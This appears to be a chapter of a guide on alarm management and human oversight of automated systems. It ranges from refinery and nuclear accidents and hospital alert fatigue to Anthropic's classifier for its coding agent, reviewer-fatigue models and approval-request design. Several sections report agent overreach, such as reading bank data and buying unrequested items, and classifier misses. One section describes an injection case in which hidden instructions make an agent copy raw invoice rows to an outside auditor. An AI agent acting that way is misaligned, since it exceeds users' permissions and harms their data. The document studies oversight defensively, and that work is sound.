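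Three documents set out good practice. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of a British guide usually known as EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is an international standard that grew out of it. In this field, an alarm is a signal that requires the operator, who supervises the system from a control room, to act.

### Removing alarms that need no action

The main method is rationalisation, in which a team reviews the alarms one by one and keeps only those that meet written criteria. According to ISA, which publishes the American standard, the team then records each alarm's trigger, cause and consequence, and the action the operator should take. According to an interview in Control Global, *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, the team first asks whether the condition is abnormal and whether the operator needs to respond. The team also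 compares the time left before harm occurs with the longest time an operator would take to respond.

If nobody needs to act, the message can go into a log. If someone needs to act but wouldn't have enough time, the plant needs an automatic shutdown, because an alarm would come too late to prevent the accident.

The test removes accurate alarms as well as false ones. For example, it would remove the San Francisco patient's true alarms for a fast heart rhythm, because the implanted device had already dealt with the rhythm and the nurse had nothing left to do.

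Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, suggests that existing plants start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. A full review should follow if dealing with these doesn't bring the plant within its targets, or if too many alarms have a high priority.

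The same guidance describes a way to test new alarm settings before applying them. The team takes the past month's or year's alarms and works out which ones operators would still have received under the new settings. If the log also records which alarms led to a necessary action, the team can check whether any of those would have disappeared. The test can't cover types of fault that didn't occur in that period, so it can miss rare faults, which are often the worst.

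In January 2018 a blowout and fire at a gas well in Oklahoma killed five workers. According to exida, a safety consultancy, the US Chemical Safety Board cited the lack of alarm rationalisation as a contributing factor, along with the lack of written principles for alarms and of any system for adjusting them to the state of the equipment.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

The standards also give target rates. These are the main ones in the IChemE guidance:

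| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a day or so | Under 5 | More than 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | More than 5% |

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. The guidance defines a flood as starting when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

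The average comes from a rough estimate of how long an alarm takes to handle. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement recover before taking the next one. Emerson, which makes control systems, is more lenient and accepts up to 288 alarms a day, or two every ten minutes. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that these numbers rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the standards, rather than on experiments.

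The supervisor in the running example receives about 209 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or more than four every ten minutes, which is poor by this measure. Raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is 0.4% would leave about 47 alerts, or about one every ten minutes. The comparison is loose because a supervisor who needs three minutes per alert can handle more alerts than an operator who has to wait for a boiler to cool. Under the IChemE guidance, other industries should adjust the figures to their own circumstances.

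An average can also hide the worst periods. Suppose a plant has 100 alarms in one ten-minute period and none for the rest of the day. It averages 0.7 alarms per ten minutes and spends 0.7% of the day in flood, so it meets both targets. Only the peak rate would show the problem, which matters because operators depend on alarms most during a plant upset.

The standards recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that operators can use priority to decide what to do first. Engineers find this hard to follow because labeling their own alarms as urgent feels safer. In a university dissertation, Hills compared company alarm records with the standards and found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share, or more than a quarter of all alarms.

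### The flood at Milford Haven

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes how an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Welsh refinery on 24 July 1994. By the end of the morning, only one unit in the cracking complex was still running. A valve at the outlet of one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel until it filled and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

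HSE found that the operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms. It also blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for risk, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to work out that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it, though having fewer alarms would not have opened the valve. No single alarm in a long list would make that imbalance obvious. Alarm floods are especially harmful because one fault upsets many measurements, each with its own alarm, and the alarms for the consequences make it hard to find the one that points to the cause.

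### Delay, grouping, suppression and shelving

Some alarms are worth keeping but sound too often. An alarm "chatters" when the measurement keeps crossing the threshold. A deadband fixes this by setting a different value for clearing the alarm than for raising it. If a tank alarm sounds at 90% full and clears only at 85%, small waves at 90% cause one alarm instead of dozens. With a delay, the alarm sounds only after the condition has lasted several seconds.

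A delay uses up time the operator may need, and it hides real events that are brief. A deadband can turn a chattering alarm into one that never clears. The hospital patient described earlier had a heart rate that hovered just above the ward's threshold. A wide deadband would probably have replaced most of the alarms with one that stayed on for days, and staff would have learned to ignore that one too. Changing that patient's threshold would have been better.

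Grouping combines alerts with the same cause into one message. If a corrupted data feed triggers 150 of the day's 209 alerts in the running example, the supervisor needs only one message about the feed. But if one of the 150 flagged decisions also has an unrelated fault, a supervisor who repairs the feed and closes the group will never see it.

State-based suppression switches off alarms that mean nothing in the equipment's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that operators have deliberately stopped. It is the most direct remedy for alarm floods, because a shutdown sets off a long series of expected alarms. But it works only if the software identifies the state correctly. At Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open, and a suppression rule that relied on that signal could have hidden the alarms the operators needed.

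Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The alarm then returns, unlike the monitors that staff disabled altogether in the hospital wards described earlier. A real fault can occur while the alarm is shelved, and the next shift may not know that it is off. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that plants count their shelved alarms, since an alarm that operators shelve every day probably needs repair.

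### Hospital programmes to remove alerts

Hospitals have started to do something similar with the alerts in their record software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The software generated 51 million alert events in the group's hospitals, nearly 93% of which interrupted no one. The other 3.7 million or so came from roughly 1,500 different alerts. The study excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

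Eleven of the 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time. A refinery would consider its alarm load badly concentrated if the ten most frequent alarms produced more than 5% of the total. The concentration of overrides in so few alerts makes the problem easier to fix, because it is feasible to repair eleven alerts but not 1,500.

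A panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff then discussed why people overrode the worst alerts. The most frequent one warned doctors that nobody had verified the medicines a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share the job of checking the medicines, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on old diagnoses, such as depression, in the patient's list of problems, when it should have used the reason for admission.

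Deleting such alerts could be dangerous, because somebody needs to check the medicines and assess patients who may be suicidal. It is better to send the alerts to the right person at the right moment. Four of the eight alerts with consistently high overrides were also hard to delete, because they existed to meet regulatory or accreditation requirements.

Another of the eleven alerts had been reasonable until the hospital's practices changed. It warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, and staff began overriding it much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic, but the rise came at about the time the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19 and introduced a narrower rule for high-risk patients. Reviewing every alert once would not have prevented this, so somebody has to keep monitoring override trends.

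The comments that users write when they override an alert can help explain why they did so. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that advised giving insulin to emergency patients. Doctors kept replying that the patient was already on insulin, and researchers discovered that the alert failed to count some earlier doses. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee collected 85,886 override comments in a year, more than its staff could read. Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts, then asked five experts to compare its summaries with those of two physicians, without saying which was which. The experts rated the model's summaries as more complete (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and about equal in accuracy. Eight alerts is a small sample, and the researchers did not test whether the summaries led to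 better alerts.

In an earlier Vanderbilt programme called Clickbusters, clinicians and software experts put alerts through a ten-step review. The programme cut unnecessary alerts by 15%, a modest reduction for so much work. In the running example, removing 15% of the 200 false alerts would leave 170 and raise the positive predictive value from 4.3% to 5%.

Neither the Mayo overrides nor the Vanderbilt reduction shows whether patients suffered less harm. Alert volume could fall by the same amount whether a programme removed only worthless alerts or also removed a few vital ones. To tell the difference, a hospital would have to track the harm each alert was meant to prevent, before and after the change.

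### A second automatic check

A designer can add a second detector that examines whatever the first one flags, instead of removing the alert. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach in the automatic checking the company introduced for its coding agent in March 2026. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check. A language model checks the rest, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding.

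Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

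The second stage receives only what the first stage flagged, so it can discard alerts but can't recover anything the first stage missed. Based on these figures, it discarded about 95% of the false alerts and 11% of the true ones that reached it.

If the detector in the running example had the same error rates, the first stage alone would send about 850 false alerts and 9.3 true ones a day. Both stages together would send 40 false alerts and 8.3 true ones. The positive predictive value would rise from about 1% to 17%, but the system would miss one more fault a day.

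Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many alerts people can open. At three minutes each, one supervisor can open 160 in a shift. The first stage alone would produce about 860 alerts, and a random 160 of them would include fewer than two real faults. With both stages, the supervisor could open all 48 alerts and see the 8.3 real faults among them. The owner would need nearly five supervisors to see as many real faults with the first stage alone. With more staff than that, or if each check took only a few seconds, the first stage alone would be safer.

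The 17% miss rate comes from only nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 are also all actions that an employee had refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. They don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. More alerts of the same kind won't fix this, because the classifier is misjudging what the user meant. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

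The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. When Anthropic also hid the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

When an action is blocked, the agent normally receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job without involving the user. So a false alarm usually leads to just one extra attempt by the agent. The agent has to stop and ask the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Handling refusals this way reduces interruptions far more than the change in the false alarm rate alone would.

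Anthropic concedes that automatic checking is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and advises against replacing such review with it for high-stakes infrastructure. In the company's later experiment, 1,053 testers blocked fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that careful reviewers are uncommon.

### Counting attention as a cost

The calculation with 160 alerts assumed the supervisor would handle the last alert as well as the first. If attention declines during the day, each alert also makes the supervisor a little worse at handling the next. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to account for the drain on attention in deferral rules, which decide what an automated system should pass to a person. An earlier method called FALCON models how an expert tires. Another, DeCCaF, limits the number of cases each expert gets but assumes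 their error rates stay constant.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a human reviewer.

Turan first looked for the threshold with the lowest total penalty, using fixed penalties for each error. Escalating a safe action added 1, and letting a dangerous one run added 5 or 50, depending on its severity. The policy with the lowest total was to escalate almost everything. This is unsurprising, because a miss can add 50 times as much as a false alarm, and the penalty for each false alarm stays the same however many there are.

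He then simulated a reviewer who tires. If the reviewer has already received ℓ actions, the chance of judging the next dangerous one correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - K)\bigr)$$

where *K* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

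| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating every action was more dangerous than escalating about two-thirds of them. A guard that escalates less than the best share of actions lets too many dangerous ones run, while escalating more than that uses up the reviewer's attention on actions that are mostly safe.

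This is a simulation with no human participants. Turan says that the shape of the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. It also depends on a guard that can rank actions better than chance. If the guard's scores were random, the reviewer would catch more dangerous actions by reviewing more actions, however tired, because reliability in this model never falls below 20%. The percentages don't transfer to other systems because Turan used 125 actions chosen to be difficult, and by his labels two-thirds of them were dangerous.

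The formula can still show how fatigue would affect the running example, assuming a capacity of 50 alerts a day and true alerts spread evenly among the false ones. The supervisor would catch 2.5 of the ten daily faults at the most sensitive setting in the earlier table of thresholds, which produces about 1,000 alerts, and 4.2 at the original setting, which produces 209. The number caught peaks at 7.5 when the threshold leaves about 47 alerts. It falls to 6 at the strictest setting because the detector misses four faults, even though the supervisor is not fatigued.

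The previous section's condition, that the expected benefit of checking an alert (*pB*) must exceed its cost (*C*), ignores fatigue. A rule that allows for it would escalate only when

$$p\,B\,r > C + A$$

where *r* is the chance that the supervisor, in their current state, recognises the fault, and *A* is the harm to expect from taking attention away from later alerts. Nobody has measured *r* or *A* well for people who supervise software agents, and Turan proposes a study to do so. Until then, an owner could approximate the rule by setting a daily budget of alerts and spending it on the cases with the highest expected harm.

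An owner with a budget must also decide what happens to the cases outside it. In Turan's model, they simply run. Blocking them would be safer in many systems, but it would also stop useful work. Anthropic's compromise is to make the agent find another way, which works only when one exists.

### Rules that people set in advance

The user could instead decide once, before the system starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with the 113 people mentioned in the previous section, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

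One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
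|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between standing rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules also didn't clearly save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

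People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which meant they would have to decide each case later. They mostly chose "ask" even for private information, where "never" would have blocked overreach without blocking any required actions. They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, so it was reasonable to want to see each case.

Many people set their rules to "ask", which explains why the rules added so little protection. It doesn't explain why people with rules did worse than people without them, since both groups could refuse an action when prompted. People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, while people who reviewed every action approved 40%. If the first group had refused as often as the second, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, and the gap between the groups would have disappeared.

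Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Part of the difference arises because people who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so more permissive people answered a larger share of them. This can't explain the overall gap, because the 40% in the table includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

The automated review group is a more direct test of whether fewer false alerts make people more careful. The model missed no overreach and raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%. People still blocked 54% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw everything, though the difference could easily be chance. The session involved only about two minutes of decisions, so nobody had time to tire of the prompts, and no real money or data was at stake, so the study can't rule out a benefit over weeks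 of use. It does suggest that people approve many unwanted actions for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Some of the actions may have looked helpful. For instance, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

Rules also need software that can identify the actions they cover. In a separate test, Yan had a language model use tools' descriptions to sort them into categories, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

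Yan suggests narrower rules, which the software could propose based on what a user approves. Someone who repeatedly allows messages to one colleague could confirm a rule for that colleague and still get prompts about everyone else. This would help only if the user had thought about the earlier approvals. As Salerno and colleagues warned, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and a rule based on them would make a tired person's habit permanent. When a user turns on automatic checking in Anthropic's software, it drops known rules that would let the agent run any code and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

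## What must a monitoring display show?

A supervisor has to know what the system is doing in order to judge the cases that filters and rules pass on, and to notice trouble that raised no alert. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the standard definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

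### From the three levels to the display

Suppose a supervisor is watching a tank that is 80% full. To perceive the situation, they need the tank's actual level. To understand it, they need at least the recent trend, because 80% is unremarkable if the level has been steady all week but worrying if it was 60% twenty minutes ago. To project how the situation will develop, they need to know what the system will do next, including scheduled steps such as starting another pump.

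A supervisor who may have to step in also needs to know how long remains. If the level is *x* and rises at a rate *v*, harm begins at a limit *L*, the supervisor takes time *d* to decide, and the intervention takes time *h* to work, then

$$\text{time remaining} = \frac{L - x}{v} - d - h$$

The tank's level is rising by one percentage point a minute, so it will overflow in 20 minutes. If the supervisor needs 10 minutes to work out what is wrong and the inlet valve takes four minutes to close, they must start investigating within six minutes to prevent the overflow.

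It is better for the display to keep the history and calculate this projection than to leave the supervisor to work it out from the raw readings. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how well people take in and interpret information, and both are scarce in an emergency. The display should also show what the projection assumes, since the six-minute projection would be wrong if a second pump started.

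### A valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and failed to close. A control room light went out when the valve lost the electrical power that had opened it. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command to close. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account published by the campaign group TMIA. If the operators had known about the leak, they could have stopped it with a backup valve.

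A light that shows the command sent to a valve matches the valve's actual position whenever the equipment works, so operators can rely on it for years without learning that it doesn't measure the position. A sensor on the valve would be better, though the position it reports can still be wrong, as it was at Milford Haven. Comparing the reported position with the flow through the pipe would expose either error. Software has the same problem when it reports a payment as "sent" after issuing the instruction, without confirming that the bank received it.

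The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found a failure at the second level of situation awareness too. The control room displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but did not directly show that the two readings together meant the water was turning to steam. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, which turned a minor incident into a serious accident.

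More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, so operators had to pick out any new alarm from dozens of old ones. Operators also told the President's Commission that a maintenance tag had covered the indicator light for a valve in the emergency water supply.

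The commission also blamed poor training and confusing procedures, so a better display might not have been enough. Its members disagreed about whether control rooms needed complete modernisation, but they all thought a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident significantly easier to manage.

### When no alerts arrive

A dashboard that lists only exceptions looks the same when the system is working well and when the detector has crashed. This is a silent failure, and it becomes harder to notice as the owner removes false alerts. If alerts in the running example arrive independently over an eight-hour shift, the chance of an hour without any depends on the threshold:

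| False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Chance of no alerts in a given hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 209 | Almost zero |
| 0.4% | 47 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 14% |

If the detector failed at the first setting, a supervisor would soon wonder why the alerts had stopped. At the third setting, an hour without alerts happens about once a shift, so a failed detector could go unnoticed until the next day.

The display therefore needs to show positive evidence that monitoring is running. A regular "heartbeat" signal from the detector proves that the program is on, but not that it is receiving data. Comparing the number of decisions the system made with the number the detector examined would reveal missing data. For a fuller test, software could send the detector an obviously faulty decision every five minutes, marked so that nobody acts on it, and confirm that an alert reaches the supervisor's screen. The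 system makes about 100 decisions in five minutes, so a crash would leave about that many unexamined before a test failed, containing an average of 0.1 faults. Passing the test doesn't prove that the detector can still catch subtle faults.

Old data can look reassuring because a frozen reading looks the same as a stable one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists delayed data among the ways oversight tools can fail. Each figure should show when it was measured, since the screen may have refreshed a second ago with an hour-old number. Once a figure is too old to act on, the display should grey it out. Missing data should appear as missing, because a blank that the software converts to zero may look like good news.

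The supervisor also needs some view of the decisions that raised no alert. Reading them one at a time achieves little, because only one of about 9,791 is faulty in the running example. Reading those that scored just below the threshold is no better than reading decisions at random. Lowering the threshold from the 2% setting to the 10% setting would flag about 800 more decisions, of which fewer than one would be faulty on average.

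Totals are more useful than individual cases for spotting some problems. Suppose the system normally refuses 12% of requests and today refuses 3%. Each approval may look normal, so the detector raises no alert, but the drop in the refusal rate shows something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues note that some signs of trouble in AI systems emerge only in aggregate. Checking a random sample of the cases that raised no alert is also worthwhile, mainly to test the detector.

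### What an approval request should contain

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that looks harmless by itself. A user asks an AI agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. One document contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. The user can recognise the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

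The paper proposes four principles for approval requests. The request should quote the user's original restriction word for word. It should show the exact action, file and recipient from a trusted record, because the agent's own description may be wrong. If any of these change after approval, the software should check again. The request should also state the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Finally, it should link each claim to the recorded events behind it and show any gaps in the evidence.

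A request should also state whether the user can undo the consequence and, if so, by when. Undoing the action may not undo the consequence. For example, an agent can remove a file from a shared folder, but it can't remove the copies other people have made.

The same information is also useful in an alert about something the system has already done. If the alert shows only "Unusual decision, score 0.97", the supervisor has to look up everything else, and each lookup adds time and effort to the check.

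### Four interfaces, 80 reviewers

Hossain and colleagues tested these ideas on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence.

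| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Organised by consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Adding information, before it was reorganised, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals. The effect of reorganising it is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the interface organised by consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Decisions were also about five seconds faster, a statistically clearer difference. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

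When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. A one-sentence statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Unsafe approvals may have fallen partly because people refused more of everything, since approvals of legitimate requests also fell as the interfaces became more detailed. Refusing legitimate requests matters more when faults are rare. Suppose the supervisor in the running example treated the day's 209 alerts as requests and performed as these volunteers did. Moving from the short description to the consequence statement would raise the number of real faults stopped from about four to seven of the nine, but it would also raise the number of sound decisions refused from about 17 to 28 and the time needed from one hour to two. Most owners would accept that.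 However, half the requests the volunteers saw contained a violation, and people who see one in 23 would probably miss more.

A consequence statement also depends on the software that traces what the agent did. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as "unknown" because it lacked evidence. It also flagged five of 120 harmless cases and marked two as unknown. Half the cases in that test were violations, and about 96% of the monitor's alerts were correct. At the base rate in the running example, the same error rates would produce more than 400 false alerts a day, and about 2% of all alerts would be correct.

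Keeping "unknown" separate from both "safe" and "violation" is sensible, and the paper suggests that designers send unknown cases to a person and name the missing evidence. In the running example, that would add about 170 cases a day. Incomplete records also reduced the share of violations the monitor caught, among those that depended on earlier steps, from 86% to 64%.

### What graders asked for

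People can have all the relevant information and still supervise in the wrong way. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 experienced graders from psychology and computer science, in four groups of three. The graders had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of the graders began by grading every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They couldn't finish this way, and many found it frustrating or felt useless. One blamed the layout, which looked so much like an ordinary pile of exams that they fell back on old habits. Afterwards, the graders thought it would be better to concentrate on certain answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual ones, and those where a mistake would make a student fail.

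The graders then designed interfaces on paper. All four groups included ways to sort or group the answers. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade, because it encouraged people to grade everything, and kept only a button to finish the task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Graders also asked to see the AI's confidence and reasoning, and wanted to discuss unusual cases with colleagues. One group added a cartoon penguin that danced at good answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that making an AI system seem more like a person could bias the people who supervise it.

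The workshops show what 12 people wanted after one frustrating session. Nobody tested whether the designs helped anyone find more errors. Still, the tendency to redo the work appeared in all four groups, and a supervisor who did the same with 10,000 decisions would get through very few. Removing the "accept" button is a simple remedy for routine decisions. Supervisors still need a way to close an alert, or colleagues won't know whether anyone has looked at it.

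### Explanations and confidence scores

Like the graders, many people want explanations, but the evidence that explanations help people catch errors is mixed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI system's help, and found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. For the invoice request, the user can check the claim in seconds with a link to the event in which the agent selected the raw rows, but not with a paragraph by the agent on why the file is appropriate.

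A display that makes checking easier can still mislead people. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others, in which a display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' own experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. Gaube and colleagues conclude from a wider body of research that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

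Studies that report only overall accuracy can hide an increase in the number of faulty decisions a supervisor accepts. Suppose an explanation makes the supervisor in the running example ten percentage points more likely to accept any flagged decision. Of the 209 decisions flagged each day, the supervisor wrongly refuses 20 fewer sound ones and accepts about one more faulty one, so accuracy rises by nine percentage points. A useful study therefore has to report acceptance of faulty and sound decisions separately, as Hossain and colleagues did.

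Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that people followed an AI system more when it showed high confidence, but this didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Confidence scores help a supervisor decide where to look first. One grader, for example, suggested starting with the answers the AI was least sure of. But scores can't reveal the errors that the system makes confidently. They are also misleading unless they match results. About 30% of the alerts marked "30%" should turn out to be real faults.

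Explanations are also a poor substitute for the rest of the display. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* argues that situation awareness depends on showing what is happening now and what comes next, whereas explanations mostly describe what the system has already done. Explanations may still help a supervisor learn over time how the system tends to behave.

### A display for the running example

Halfway through an ordinary shift, with the detector at the 0.4% setting, the supervisor's main screen could look like this:

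| Part of the screen | What it shows | What it would help reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 5,000 decisions made and 5,000 examined; last test case caught two minutes ago; newest data 20 seconds old | A dead detector or a frozen feed |
| Results | Decisions that other systems have confirmed, rejected or not yet answered | Commands that had no effect |
| All decisions | Share of each outcome today, beside the usual range for this time of day | A widespread fault that raises no alerts |
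| Next hour | Scheduled decisions with the largest consequences, and the last moment to stop each | Harm that the supervisor can still prevent |
| Alerts | Three open alerts, ordered by expected harm and time remaining | Individual faults |

If the data are too old, the affected figures turn grey and the supervisor gets one alert about the data feed. Routine decisions have no "accept" button, so the display doesn't prompt the supervisor to redo them.

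An opened alert begins with the rule or instruction that applies to the case, then the exact decision and its consequence. Below these are the deadline for undoing the decision, earlier decisions about the same person or account, and links to the records. Anything the software couldn't establish appears as unknown. The alert also shows how often past checks found similar alerts to be real. It shows the system's argument for its decision only if the supervisor asks for it.

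The monitoring display should include the stop control and, beside it, a count of the decisions that have taken effect since someone pressed it. The count should come from the systems that carry out the decisions, because a light confirming the stop command wouldn't show whether they had actually stopped. At Three Mile Island, a control-room light indicated only the command sent to a relief valve, so operators didn't realize the valve was stuck open.

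## How many supervisors does an automated system need?

A good display helps supervisors handle each alert faster, but an alert still has to wait if everyone on duty is busy. A detected fault can cause harm during that wait.

### Workload and utilisation

Workload is the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the time each one takes to handle. The detector in the running example raises about 209 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or 26 an hour. At three minutes each, they create 78 minutes of work every hour. Utilisation is the workload divided by the staff time available. One supervisor would have a utilisation of 131% and fall behind by six alerts an hour. Two supervisors would each be busy 65% of the time, and three would each be busy 44% of the time.

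Paying two supervisors who are each idle a third of the time may look wasteful, but alerts don't arrive evenly. In 1917 Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen telephone company, published formulas for how long callers wait when all the lines are busy. The one now known as Erlang C works equally well for alerts waiting for a supervisor. Let λ be the number of alerts an hour, μ the number that one supervisor can handle in an hour, *c* the number of supervisors, and *a* = λ/μ the workload. The chance that an alert has to wait is

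$$P = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

and the average wait, counting the alerts that somebody opens at once, is

$$\frac{P}{c\mu-\lambda}$$

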